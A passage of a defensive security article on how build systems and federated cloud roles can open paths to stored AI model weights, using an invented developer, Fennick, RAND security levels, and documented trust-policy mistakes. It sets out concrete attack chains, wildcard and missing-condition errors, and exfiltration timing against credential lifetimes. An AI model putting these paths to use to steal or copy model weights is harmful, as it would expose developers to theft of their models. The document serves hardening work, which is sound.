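# Workload identity federation and build-system trust as routes to stored model weights

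## What lies between a build system and stored model weights?

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. They hold most of the value of that training, and a thief who copies them needs little else to use the model. A report on securing model weights by the American research organization RAND (2024) lists only two other requirements: computing power to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The weights are stored as ordinary but very large files, a terabyte or more for some frontier models. Developers commonly keep them in object storage, a cloud service that holds each file as an "object" in a named container called a bucket. The weight store consists of this storage and the encryption keys needed to read it.

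Build systems, also known as CI/CD (continuous integration and delivery), turn source code into running software. When an engineer changes the code in a repository, the build system starts a job on a machine, called the runner, which compiles and tests the code and often deploys it to a cloud. To deploy, the job needs cloud credentials. The older practice is to paste a long-lived key into the build system's settings, but such secrets leak. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a widely used code host, contain an exposed secret. Workload identity federation replaces the stored key with a signed token from the job's own platform, which the job exchanges for cloud credentials that soon expire. The customer writes a rule that determines whose tokens the cloud accepts. If the rule is too loose, a job that shouldn't have access can get credentials without a stolen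 key.

Cloud customers extend much the same trust to outside vendors, their own other accounts and software running in other clouds. Permissions determine whether any of these can reach the weight store.

### Two permissions for one file

Cloud providers encrypt stored objects by default. If the storage service also manages the key, a reader needs only permission to read the object, and the service decrypts it automatically. A customer can instead choose a customer-managed key, which is held in a separate key service and has its own policy. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the storage service then calls the key service using the reader's permissions, so the request fails unless the reader is allowed both to read the object and to use the key.

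The second permission is useful because a different team can control it. If an engineer opens the bucket too widely by mistake, nothing is exposed as long as the key policy still allows only two roles. The second permission is much less useful when one role holds both, which is convenient and probably common. Google Cloud does not require readers to have the second permission, because the storage service uses the key under its own identity. Anyone with permission to read the object therefore gets the plaintext.

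### Principals, roles and edges

A principal is any human or machine identity, such as an engineer or a build job, that can make requests to a cloud. Principals often work through a role, a cloud identity that they can take on for a limited time to use its permissions. (Role is AWS's term; the nearest Google equivalent is a service account.) A role's trust policy sets out who may take it on and under what conditions, and its permission policy sets out what a principal may do with the role's credentials. A careless trust policy does little harm if the role has almost no permissions, but one line added to the trust policy can make a role with broad permissions unsafe, even if that role had been safe for years.

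Buckets and keys can also have policies, and these can directly name principals in another AWS account, which is a set of cloud resources that other accounts cannot access by default. A defender who reads only the roles will therefore miss some of the ways in. The most important entries to look for are external principals, which belong to another organization but appear in one's own trust policies.

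Defenders combine these facts in an attack graph. Every principal, repository, role and data store is a node, and an arrow, called a privilege edge, runs from one node to another wherever control of the first gives control of the second, or access through it. The edge represents what the policies permit, even if no one has ever used it, and following it requires no software flaw. Permission to make changes also creates edges. For example, a role that can rewrite the policies on the bucket and the key has an edge to the weights even if it cannot currently read a single object.

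The two-permission rule makes the last step awkward to draw. On AWS, an edge into encrypted weights exists only where the object permission and the key permission meet in the same hands, and a plain arrow has no way to express that "and". A graph that draws the arrow for the object permission alone will report paths that do not work. (How particular tools draw edges, above all between organizations, varies a good deal.)

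### Fennick, an invented developer

Fennick is a fictional AI developer whose layout follows common practice among large cloud customers. How closely it resembles any real AI developer is a guess.

Fennick has two relevant repositories. The toolkit repository is public and holds an open-source library to which anyone may propose changes. The infrastructure repository is private and holds infrastructure as code (files describing Fennick's cloud resources), which a pipeline applies automatically. Both repositories run their builds on a hosted CI/CD service that Fennick does not own. Fennick keeps three accounts on AWS. The build account stores packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run), the training account runs the training clusters, and the weights account holds the finished weights and the key that protects them. A monitoring vendor watches all three. Fennick serves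 its models to customers from a second cloud because that is where it could get the chips.

Four kinds of outside trust run into these accounts.

| Kind of trust | Who is outside | Role at Fennick | Purpose of the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build system | Jobs from the two repositories, on the hosted CI/CD service | Publisher (toolkit jobs); deployer (infrastructure jobs) | Publisher uploads packages and images to the build account; deployer creates and changes resources and policies in all three accounts |
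| Vendor | The monitoring company's own cloud account | Monitor | Reads settings and metrics in all three accounts |
| Sister account | Training jobs in the training account | Archiver, in the weights account | Saves finished weights and reads earlier ones back |
| Other cloud | Serving machines in the second cloud | Server, in the weights account | Copies released weights out for serving |

The sister account belongs to Fennick, but it counts as outside because Fennick has to decide whether the weights account should trust it. A compromise of the sister account would reach the weights account through the same kind of policy as a compromise of a stranger's account.

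The shortest path starts at the infrastructure repository. Whoever controls a job there controls the deployer role, which can rewrite the policies on the bucket and the key. Even if Fennick gave the role no read permission, that person could use it to add one.

The path from the toolkit repository is longer. A toolkit job assumes the publisher role and uses it to replace a container image in the build account. A training job then runs that image, assumes the archiver role, and uses it to read the weights. An engineer reviewing any one of these links would probably approve it, since each has an ordinary purpose. The problem is visible only when someone maps the whole chain, and three different teams own its parts.

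If monitor can read only settings and metrics, the vendor's path exposes a good deal of information about Fennick but no weights. If somebody chose a ready-made policy that permits reading everything, the path reaches the stored objects, and whether it exposes the weights depends on the key. The second cloud's path is meant to reach the weights, so Fennick can narrow it but cannot remove it without ceasing to serve its models there.

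### Attack vectors and security levels

RAND's report is the usual reference for threats to stored weights. It draws on the literature and on interviews with more than thirty experts. It lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. No vector is named for federation or build-system trust, so placing Fennick's paths among them takes some inference.

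The build system falls under supply chain attacks, in RAND's vector for services and equipment the organization uses, which includes CI/CD infrastructure, code repositories and stores of compiled artifacts. The monitoring company falls under vendors with access to information, as does GitHub, which is one of RAND's examples. Another case in this category is the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for other companies. Attackers came in through one of Okta's vendors and gained access to 366 of its customers.

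A trust policy that admits the wrong principal falls under incorrect configuration, in RAND's category for bypassing the primary security system. RAND cites a similar incident from 2023, in which Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data because an Azure access token gave permission to more data than intended. The incident didn't involve a build job, but the fault to worry about at Fennick is the same one, a valid credential that grants more access than its owner thinks. The category also includes additional, less secure copies of the data, which would cover any copies Fennick leaves in the training account or sends to the second cloud.

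RAND describes moving from one role to the next along the graph as expanding illegitimate access. It is also particularly concerned about "break glass" access, where someone in operations can reach every encryption key for administrative reasons or in an emergency. RAND had people in mind, but Deployer has much the same power, and that power is used every working day.

The experts largely agreed on how serious the configuration and credential vectors are, but their views on supply chain attacks varied a lot. They were scoring attacks on an average technology company with only basic defenses, so their scores don't directly apply to a developer that has spent heavily on security.

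The levels are cumulative, and only some of the measures in each bear on build and federated access.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Measures that bear on these routes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege; a log of which account opened the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate attempts | Keys in a key management system, with authentication of their own; a running record of which roles and services can reach which resources; logs that nobody can edit; security review of vendors |
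| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No third-party service with access to the weights; two people to approve any change to sensitive code; no direct read access even for authorized staff; approval by several people for each full copy |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on the rate of output; all software built to Level 3 of SLSA, a framework for software supply chain security |
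| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use; no alternative way to recover keys |

The record that SL2 requires is close to an attack graph, or at least to the list of edges needed to draw one. SL2 also classifies any code or configuration file that affects the system's security as sensitive, which includes Fennick's whole infrastructure repository. Sensitive interactions require a person to use a hardware security key. A build job cannot do that, so a developer has to find an equivalent for machines.

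At SL3, Fennick would have to change its design. Server has plain read access to complete weights, which SL3 forbids even for trusted staff. The ban on third-party services is harder to interpret. It cannot cover every outside company, because RAND lets developers keep weights with a cloud provider at this level. The hosted CI/CD service never touches the weights in normal operation, but it runs the jobs that control deployer, and deployer can grant itself access. Fennick fails on a strict reading of the ban, which seems the right one because an attacker inside the CI/CD service could use this indirect access to reach the weights.

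At Fennick, the server routinely moves complete copies of the weights to another cloud, so a theft through that role would look like a release. This layout also fits poorly with RAND's assumption that the size of frontier models helps the defender because copying terabytes is easier to notice or block.

RAND has since extended the framework to research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 vectors and five levels of its own, with compartmentalization as the organizing principle, and includes source code among the places where the secrets reside.

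### What is public about real developers

Little is public about what lies between a build system and stored model weights. Some developers have described their security in general terms, but none seems to have published the trust policies, key policies or build permissions around its weight store, which one would need to map the paths from a build system to the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, said that weights tend to be in data centers, though researchers still sometimes kept them on their own machines and laptops. She put most frontier developers somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, but said that this was her own estimate and that nobody states it publicly.

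A more recent estimate, reported by the Financial Times in December 2026, similarly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, reports that Rosen thought the necessary changes included isolation from external networks and tighter supply-chain controls. Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state-backed hackers, according to Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.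 In reply to the story, Anthropic accepted that it needs to invest more against state threats, and OpenAI pointed to its many layers of protection, according to Newsit's Greek account, *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

We can conclude little about build systems from this. The ban on third-party access and the two-person rule for sensitive code both first appear at SL3, but a company just below that level might have both and lack something else, such as sweeps of its premises for unauthorized devices.

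No public account up to early December 2026 confirms that anyone has stolen frontier weights through a build system or a federated role. RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Both began with copies that the developer had given to people outside the company, so neither is an example of such a theft.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Companies also do not always disclose breaches promptly. An intruder got into an OpenAI staff forum in early 2023, and ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that the company told its staff and board that April but not the public. The intruder is not believed to have reached training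 data or algorithms.

The closest recent event is from September 2026, when International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI had reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. The shortest path at Fennick begins with private code. But read access to a repository does not include the right to change it, and an attacker would gain control of deployer only through a change that the pipeline accepts.

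## How does a build job obtain cloud credentials without a stored key?

When Fennick's pipeline accepts a change to the infrastructure repository, the CI/CD service starts a job that holds no AWS credentials. The job requests an OpenID Connect (OIDC) token, a signed statement that identifies the workload, from its platform and exchanges it for temporary credentials for a role. No single standard governs this exchange. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (Segat, 2026) describes workload identity federation as a practice that cloud vendors put together from existing login standards, beginning with Google Cloud in 2021. The details differ between clouds, so suppose that Fennick builds on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, and deploys to AWS.

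### From GitHub Actions to AWS

Before any job runs, an administrator registers GitHub in the AWS account as an issuer (a service that signs OIDC tokens) and writes a trust policy for the role. The exchange then takes five steps.

1. The job asks GitHub for a token and states the audience, meaning the service that should receive it. GitHub refuses unless the job's definition includes a permission named `id-token: write`. Despite its name, this permission only lets the job fetch a token.
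2. GitHub fills in the other claims (named fields) from its own records of the job, such as the repository and the branch, and signs the token with a private key. The job cannot change a claim afterwards without breaking the signature.
3. The job sends the token to AWS's Security Token Service with the name of the role it wants.
4. AWS checks the signature against GitHub's public keys, checks that the token has not expired, and checks that the account has registered the issuer. It then compares the audience and other claims with the role's trust policy.
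5. If everything matches, AWS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. Together they let the holder act as the role until they expire.

The request in step 3 needs no AWS credentials, according to AWS's reference page for the call, *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a token for their own job and present it to request any role whose identifier they know. Because the token's signature is valid, only the role's trust policy prevents them from assuming the role.

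Here is a token from Fennick's infrastructure repository next to a trust policy for deployer. The names and numbers are invented, and the formats follow GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*.

| Field | In the job's token | In deployer's trust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | GitHub's standard issuer address | Names that issuer as the trusted party |
| Audience (`aud`) | `sts.amazonaws.com` | Must equal `sts.amazonaws.com` |
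| Subject (`sub`) | `repo:fennick@48213/infrastructure@90577:environment:production` | Must equal this whole string |
| Repository number (`repository_id`) | `90577` | Must equal `90577` |
| Branch (`ref`) | `refs/heads/main` | No condition |
| Issue and expiry times (`iat`, `exp`) | 300 seconds apart | No condition needed; AWS always rejects expired tokens |

The cloud provider decides whether to issue credentials mainly by checking the token's subject claim. GitHub begins this claim with the repository. If the job refers to a deployment environment (a named target to which GitHub can attach approval and branch rules), the claim ends with the environment's name. Otherwise, it ends with `pull_request` if a pull request started the job, or with the branch or tag if not.

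AWS ignores any claim that the policy doesn't check. Fennick's token names the main branch, but AWS would accept a token from any other branch of the repository if the job referred to the production environment. Fennick is relying on branch rules in GitHub, which may not have been set. Fennick could also add a condition on `ref` to the policy.

The numbers after the @ signs are recent. The older subject contained only names, so if an organization gave up its name, whoever took the name next could produce the same subject and pass the old policy. GitHub (2026) made the numbered format the default for repositories created, renamed or transferred after 15 July 2026. Other repositories keep the old format until their owners opt in. Both formats will probably be in use for years, and when a repository switches to the new one, an exact-match policy stops working until someone updates the policy.

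The condition on the repository number has also been possible only since February 2026, when AWS (2026) announced support for claims specific to GitHub and three other issuers. Before then, AWS customers could test little in a GitHub token beyond its audience and subject. AWS lists nine GitHub claims, including the repository number, the branch, the environment and the reusable workflow (a centrally kept build definition that other repositories call). GitHub's setup guide for AWS still has a note that AWS does not support custom claims, so engineers who follow it may write weaker policies than they could.

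AWS can check these nine claims only during the token exchange. It keeps the audience and subject in the session, where policies on other services can test them, but drops the other claims. A policy on the weights bucket could therefore check the subject of the job behind a request, but not the job's repository number.

### When the exchange opens a path to the weights

A privilege edge from a job to the weights exists only if every check in the exchange passes and the role has permission to access the weight store. Fennick can therefore break an edge by making any one check fail or by removing the role's access to the store.

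The deployer role meets the rule because it can rewrite policies, while the publisher role does not meet it. A toolkit job passes all the checks in publisher's trust policy, but that role's permissions don't extend beyond the build account, so only the longer path through a replaced container image remains.

AWS lets a job request fewer permissions than the role allows by attaching a session policy to its request. The credentials then carry only the permissions that appear in both the session policy and the role. This helps against accidents, but an intruder who controls the job can leave the session policy out, so the edge should reflect the role's full permissions.

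### Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra

Google Cloud's *Workload Identity Federation* describes several objects that together do the work of an AWS trust policy. An administrator creates a workload identity pool, a container for outside identities, and adds a provider that records the issuer. The provider has an attribute mapping, which copies claims from the outside token into Google's own fields. The mapping must at least fill `google.subject`, which identifies the workload in access rules and logs. The provider can also have an attribute condition, an expression that must be true before Google accepts the token.

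A job that satisfies the condition receives a federated token, which gives it an identity on Google Cloud but no access until an administrator grants it. With direct access, the administrator gives the federated identity permissions on the resource itself, such as a bucket. With service-account impersonation, the administrator lets the federated identity act as a service account, and the job can use whatever that account can access. Google recommends direct access, with impersonation for services that do not fully support direct access.

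Google Cloud's *Configure Workload Identity Federation with deployment pipelines* includes a worked example of direct access, in which a federated identity gets permission to read the objects in a bucket. If the bucket held model weights, that single grant would be enough for the identity to read them, because Google requires no separate key permission. A defender tracing paths to the weights would miss the grant if they reviewed only the service accounts.

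The same guide suggests a condition for GitHub that tests the repository's owner, with an optional test of the branch. At Fennick, the owner test alone would admit jobs from the public toolkit repository and the infrastructure repository to the same pool, so only the access grants would separate them. That can be a sound design, but Google also lets an administrator grant access to every identity that shares an attribute value, such as the repository's owner. A single grant to all identities with Fennick as the owner would give the toolkit jobs the same access as the infrastructure jobs.

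Microsoft's identity service, Entra, has the simplest arrangement of the three clouds. An administrator attaches a federated identity credential to an application or a managed identity (roughly Entra's counterpart of a role). The credential records an issuer, a subject and an audience, but contains no secret. In the standard form, a token must match all three values exactly. Entra then issues an access token for the application or managed identity, whose role assignments determine what the job can reach.

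Exact matching leaves less room for a loose pattern but takes more upkeep. *OIDC immutable subjects*, the British Ministry of Justice's guidance for infrastructure teams, warns that any repository that switches to GitHub's numbered subjects needs matching updates to its Entra credentials. If a team forgets the update, the job is locked out, which is inconvenient but safe.

### Private and shared issuers

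A trust policy has to check more of a token when unrelated customers share the issuer. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* distinguishes private from shared issuers. A private issuer's address belongs to one organization, so the address alone identifies the customer. A shared issuer signs tokens for many unrelated customers from one address, so the cloud provider can tell them apart only by the claims in each token.

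The build services CircleCI and Microsoft's Azure DevOps give each customer organization its own issuer address, and CircleCI's includes the organization's number. GitHub, GitLab's hosted service and Terraform Cloud, which applies infrastructure as code, each have a standard address that their customers share. However, an administrator of a GitHub enterprise account can switch to an issuer address that ends in the enterprise's name, and the cloud can then refuse tokens from everyone else before it checks any other claim.

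The audience stops someone from using a token meant for one service at another, but it doesn't identify whose job requested the token. AWS's official sign-in action for GitHub jobs requests `sts.amazonaws.com` for every customer by default, and Azure's sign-in action also has one default value for all customers.

A customer-specific audience is only a small improvement, because the job chooses the audience when it requests the token. GitHub's default is the address of the repository's owner, and GitHub suggests that a cloud customer can use it to admit only that owner's workflows. This seems to overstate the protection, since a stranger's job could get a token with Fennick's audience, although the token's subject would still name the stranger's repository. On Google Cloud, the expected audience defaults to the path of the customer's own provider, according to StepSecurity, which maintains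 a version of the Google sign-in action. That prevents reuse of a token between Google customers, but a stranger who knows the path can also request a token with that audience.

AWS now refuses to create or edit a role that trusts GitHub's shared address unless the trust policy tests the subject. It does not apply the rule to existing policies until someone edits them, so an old policy without a subject test can stay in force indefinitely. The customer is also responsible for choosing a subject value narrow enough to be useful.

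### What federation removes and what it leaves

The alternative is to store a cloud key in the build system. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) lists the usual faults of stored keys: they tend to have broad permissions, several pipelines often share one key, and someone has to replace each by hand. They also turn up in logs and command histories. Google Cloud can put an expiry date on such keys, but recommends this mainly for work outside production. Developers are used to keys that don't expire, so an expiry can cause outages that are hard to diagnose.

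Federation removes the long-lived secret, so a log that leaked last year contains, at worst, a token that expired within minutes and credentials that expired within hours. This is a large gain because, judging by RAND's figures, secrets often end up in code.

A trust policy's conditions can still admit too many identities. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* recounts that in 2023 several groups of researchers found companies whose trust policies had no subject condition, which allowed any GitHub user to assume their roles. An attacker can exploit such a policy without finding a stored key. They need only the role's identifier, because GitHub will sign a suitable token on request.

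The new risk is easier to manage in one respect. Fennick cannot know how many copies of a stored key exist or who has them, but it can work out which jobs its trust policies admit, provided someone reads them. Avirneni warns that role mappings multiply with repositories and become hard to audit, and that conditions break when teams reorganize their pipelines. An engineer under pressure to fix a broken deployment may well replace the condition with a wider one.

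Avirneni's remedy is SPIFFE, an open standard under which software on the customer's machines checks each workload and issues its identity. This reduces reliance on the build platform's description of the job. But in his AWS example, the workload still presents a signed token and AWS checks the token's subject against a trust policy, so whoever writes that policy can make the same mistake.

Neither stored keys nor workload identity federation protects against an intruder inside a legitimate build job. The intruder can read a stored key or request a token that passes every check.

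### Do short lifetimes protect the weights?

Google Cloud says that short-lived credentials create less risk than long-lived ones such as service-account keys. This is generally true, but for model weights the protection depends on whether a thief can copy out the complete set before the credentials expire, because one successful theft is enough.

At an assumed 10 gigabits a second, one terabyte (8,000 gigabits) takes 800 seconds to transfer, or a little over 13 minutes. Large cloud machines can reach that rate, but an ordinary build runner may be much slower. The table applies the rate to the credential lifetimes in the AWS and Google documentation.

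| Credential | Lifetime | Data moved at 10 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Google federated token, from a GitHub token that lasts 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.375 terabytes |
| AWS role session, shortest | 15 minutes | 1.125 terabytes |
| AWS role session or Google service-account token, default | 1 hour | 4.5 terabytes |
| AWS role session or Google service-account token, longest | 12 hours | 54 terabytes |

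Even the shortest AWS session is long enough for a one-terabyte model. Fennick cannot insist on the shortest one anyway. The job chooses its session length, up to a maximum set on the role, and AWS does not allow a maximum below one hour. AWS does have a condition key for duration, but it does not apply to role sessions. (A session that one role obtains through another lasts an hour at most, according to AWS's *durationSeconds*.)

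With Google's direct access, a federated token expires together with the outside token behind it, according to Google Cloud's *Token types*. The outside token in GitHub's published example lasts five minutes, so a thief who had stolen only the federated token would need about 27 gigabits a second to copy a terabyte of model weights before it expired. Impersonation gives the thief longer, because service-account tokens last an hour by default. An administrator must change an organization setting to allow more than an hour.

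None of these limits stops an intruder who still controls the job, since the job can request a new token and repeat the exchange for as long as it runs. A slow runner also gives little protection, because the intruder can copy the credentials to faster machines, or to several at once. Google's tokens are by default bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, and AWS's temporary credentials also work away from the runner unless a policy restricts where requests may come from. Google cannot revoke its federated or service-account tokens before they expire.

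Short lifetimes therefore protect Fennick well against someone who finds old credentials but poorly against someone who is using fresh ones. To slow the second person, Fennick would need to limit how fast data can leave, which RAND requires in hardware at SL4. To keep a terabyte from leaving within a one-hour session, Fennick would have to keep the weight store's total output below about 2.2 gigabits a second. That limit would also slow every release to the second cloud, and a thief who could open another session would still get the rest.

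## Which errors in trust conditions admit the wrong repository?

Short credential lifetimes don't help if a trust policy accepts a stranger's job. Most of the documented errors concern the subject claim. The broadest is not checking the subject at all, which lets any repository on GitHub assume the role. The narrowest is naming the right repository but accepting any job in it.

### Exact and pattern matching

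In an AWS trust policy, `StringEquals` requires the token's subject to match the specified value exactly. `StringLike` compares the subject with a pattern, in which an asterisk stands for any run of characters and a question mark for a single character. AWS says both operators are case-sensitive.

Under `StringEquals`, an asterisk is an ordinary character. The open-source project Steampipe gives a wildcard under this operator as an example of an invalid condition. A policy that used `StringEquals` with `repo:fennick/infrastructure:*` would admit only a subject that ended in an actual asterisk, so in practice it would admit nobody. *Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) prints a sample policy with this combination and mistakenly treats it as admitting the repository's jobs. The mistake is harmless until an engineer, trying to find out why a deployment fails, changes the operator to `StringLike`, which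 opens the role to every job in the repository.

`StringLike` also ignores the subject's structure. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* describes the comparison as a "patternless match", which means that an asterisk can match text that includes slashes and colons, so only the fixed text around the asterisk limits which subjects match.

The table shows four errors as they might appear in the trust policy for deployer, the role that can rewrite the policies on Fennick's weight store.

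| Error | Condition on the subject | Jobs it admits | Corrected form |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subject condition | None; the policy tests only the audience | Any job in any GitHub repository | `StringEquals` with `repo:fennick@48213/infrastructure@90577:environment:production` |
| Pattern that matches other organizations | `StringLike` with `repo:fennick*/infrastructure*:environment:production` | Production jobs in similarly named repositories of any owner whose name begins with "fennick" | `StringEquals` with the complete subject; during a change of format, both the old and the new one |
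| Organization-wide wildcard | `StringLike` with `repo:fennick@48213/*` | Any job in any Fennick repository, including future ones | `StringEquals` with a list of the complete subjects that need the role |
| Repository-wide wildcard | `StringLike` with `repo:fennick@48213/infrastructure@90577:*` | Any branch, tag, environment or pull request in the infrastructure repository | `StringEquals` with the subject ending in `environment:production`, or in `ref:refs/heads/main` if the job uses no environment |

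### No subject condition

In 2023 an administrator could make this mistake by accepting the defaults. Rezonate's *From GitHub to Account Takeover* reports that AWS's setup screens added only an audience test and showed a warning about missing conditions only to someone who went on to edit the policy. The test excluded nobody because customers share the default audience.

Three groups of researchers looked for such roles around that time, using much the same method. They collected role identifiers from companies' public build definitions on GitHub, then requested each role with a token from their own repository. If the cloud returned credentials, the role was open to anyone.

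*No keys attached* (2023), by the cloud monitoring company Datadog, covers more than 500 roles in more than 275 AWS accounts. Datadog got credentials for "a number of" them but did not publish the number. Rijal, Nipper and Emek of Tinder report in *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations* that they expected to find one or two open roles but found several affected organizations within hours. They don't give a total either. Rezonate, an identity security company, tested about 1,500 roles and service accounts across AWS and Google Cloud in April 2023 and found dozens open to anyone. If "dozens" means 24 to 99, the share was 1.6% to 6.6%.

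That range is the best available figure, but it describes companies whose role identifiers were public. A private infrastructure repository like Fennick's would not have appeared in any of the samples. Companies that keep their build definitions private may be more careful, or they may make the same mistakes where outsiders can't see them. Keeping the identifier private is weak protection, since Datadog notes that outsiders can also guess likely role names.

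Expertise does not seem to prevent the error. Rijal and colleagues found several open roles in AWS's own accounts. One published container images of code examples for AWS's customers, and an older role in the same repository's history had a label suggesting administrator access. The publishing role resembles Fennick's publisher, whose images the training jobs run. If Fennick's publisher role were open, any GitHub user could start on the longer path to the weights.

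Datadog blamed the errors on poor understanding of the token exchange and on unofficial guides with insecure examples. The official instructions from AWS and GitHub were correct.

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) used a role to back up its GitHub repositories to AWS. GDS defined the role in Terraform, an infrastructure-as-code tool. The file contained a test of the audience and an exact test of the subject, limited to the main branch of one repository, but each test was under its own `StringEquals` heading. When two entries in such a block have the same name, Terraform keeps only the last, so it discarded the subject test without an error and the policy that reached AWS tested only the audience.

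Datadog confirmed that the role's credentials gave access to private repositories. The role could also write to every repository in the backup account, including copies of the code that defined GDS's infrastructure. GDS said an intruder could not have changed its live applications immediately, because the copies were only a backup, but restoring from a tampered backup might have changed them. GDS fixed the policy within 26 hours by putting both tests under one heading, and removed the role's permission to read the repositories. It found no sign of exploitation in its logs.

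A reviewer could read that file carefully and still approve it, so the reliable check is to read the policy stored in AWS. Fennick's deployer policy would be in the same kind of file, and the same mistake there would let any GitHub user rewrite the policies on the weight store. None of this research tested the trust policies of a known weight store, so applying it to AI developers is an inference from ordinary cloud customers.

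### A pattern that matches other organizations

Rezonate also describes conditions that test the subject but have a wildcard inside the organization's name. In its example, the administrator meant to admit all of the company's repositories, but the pattern accepts any organization whose name begins with "rezonate", so an outsider could register "rezonateX" and gain admission.

This error is harder to measure, because a tester has to register a new GitHub organization for every target. Rezonate did so for 20 randomly chosen organizations and found one that was vulnerable. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 25%.

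The safe and unsafe patterns can differ by one character. `repo:fennick/*` admits only repositories in the fennick organization, because the slash ends the name. `repo:fennick*` also admits repositories in fennick-labs and any other organization whose name starts with "fennick", including one a stranger registers.

GitHub's change to numbered subjects gives engineers a new reason to write an unsafe pattern. While a repository is changing over, its tokens may begin with either `repo:fennick/` or `repo:fennick@48213/`, and a single pattern can accept both, like the one in the second row of the table. The fixed text after the asterisk does not keep strangers out, because they can choose the names of their own repository and environment. It is safer to list both complete subjects under `StringEquals`, which accepts a match with either, and to delete the old one after the change. A pattern that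 includes the number is safe against strangers, because GitHub does not allow @ in the names of owners or repositories.

An exact match can also admit other organizations if the subject doesn't identify the owner. GitHub lets an organization choose which claims make up its subjects. One example subject in GitHub's documentation contains only a custom property, which is a label that the organization attaches to its repositories. Another organization could probably define the same property with the same value and produce an identical subject. Repositories on the numbered format always include the owner's and repository's numbers in the subject, but a stranger could use an older repository without those numbers. Palo Alto Networks has an automated check that flags generic claims in the subject and unsafe orderings of claims. Order matters because a wildcard at the end of a pattern accepts any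 value for whatever comes last, which may be the owner.

### An organization-wide wildcard

BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* calls repository-wide patterns "extremely common" and organization-wide patterns even more common, but gives no count for either. An organization-wide pattern is appealing because it replaces separate mappings for each repository, which Avirneni warned are hard to maintain.

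Suppose Fennick grows from just the infrastructure repository to forty repositories. Eight people can change the infrastructure repository, and 150 can change at least one of the forty. If the trust condition requires an exact subject, only production jobs in the infrastructure repository can use deployer, and at most eight people can write those jobs. If it accepts `repo:fennick@48213/*`, every job in all forty repositories can use deployer, so 150 people have access to it. Most of them probably don't know they have this access, and some may be volunteers who maintain the public toolkit and don't work for Fennick.

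Under an organization-wide grant, anyone who can write to one of the organization's repositories can add a job that assumes the role, according to BoostSecurity's *Weak GitHub OIDC Claim Verification*. The 150 people with write access therefore need no permissions in AWS. The pattern also matches repositories created later, so if Fennick lets every member of its GitHub organization create repositories, every member could assume the role.

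The extra repositories also give an intruder more places to start. If each of forty repositories had an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one would be compromised is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The 1% is an assumption, and real repositories share staff and software, so their risks aren't independent. In 2026 Datadog found that 38% of organizations had at least one GitHub workflow (a build definition) that was vulnerable to injected commands or had a dangerous trigger. Under an organization-wide pattern, one such workflow is enough to admit an intruder if its job can request tokens, even in a repository unrelated to infrastructure.

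BoostSecurity advises giving such a role minimal permissions and restricting more powerful roles to protected branches or tags. An organization-wide role that could only download shared packages would be reasonable at Fennick. Publisher is a harder case. An organization-wide pattern would let jobs in all forty repositories replace the images that training jobs run, but a reviewer could easily consider the role low-risk because its permissions stop at the build account. Fennick should therefore judge a role's permissions by where they eventually lead on the attack graph.

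### A repository-wide wildcard

Many engineers would not consider a repository-wide wildcard an error. Datadog's 2023 study uses one to illustrate normal configuration. The sample policy that Rijal and colleagues call secure is looser, because it admits any repository in the organization whose name begins with the given text. Both patterns exclude outsiders, which was the researchers' aim.

When a role can reach model weights, Fennick also has to guard against its own staff and intruders who have taken over a staff account. The wildcard after the repository's name accepts jobs from every branch. Even if Fennick requires a second person to approve changes to the main branch, one engineer can create a new branch, change the build definition there, and run a job that assumes the deployer role before anyone has reviewed the change. This lets one person bypass the two-person rule that RAND sets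 at SL3.

An exact match can also be broad for pull requests, whose jobs often run unreviewed code. The default subject for these jobs identifies neither the branch nor the author, so `StringEquals` with a subject ending in `pull_request` admits every pull-request job in the repository that doesn't refer to an environment. In a public repository such as the toolkit, other GitHub settings determine whether a stranger's pull request can obtain a token.

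A wildcard in a subject condition may have started as a quick fix after the condition stopped matching. For example, adding an environment to a deployment job changes the end of its subject, so a condition that lists only the old subject rejects the job. Listing both subjects would restore access as well as a wildcard would, without admitting any others.

Datadog's *IAM role can be assumed by any GitHub Action* offers a better model than the earlier study, with an exact subject that ends in the main branch. If jobs for pull requests need cloud access for tests, Fennick can give them a separate role that cannot read the weights or change any policy. A pattern such as `ref:refs/heads/release*` is only a partial improvement, because anyone who can create a branch can usually choose a name that matches. (Conditions on environments and approved workflows can narrow the role further.)

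### AWS's rule for shared issuers

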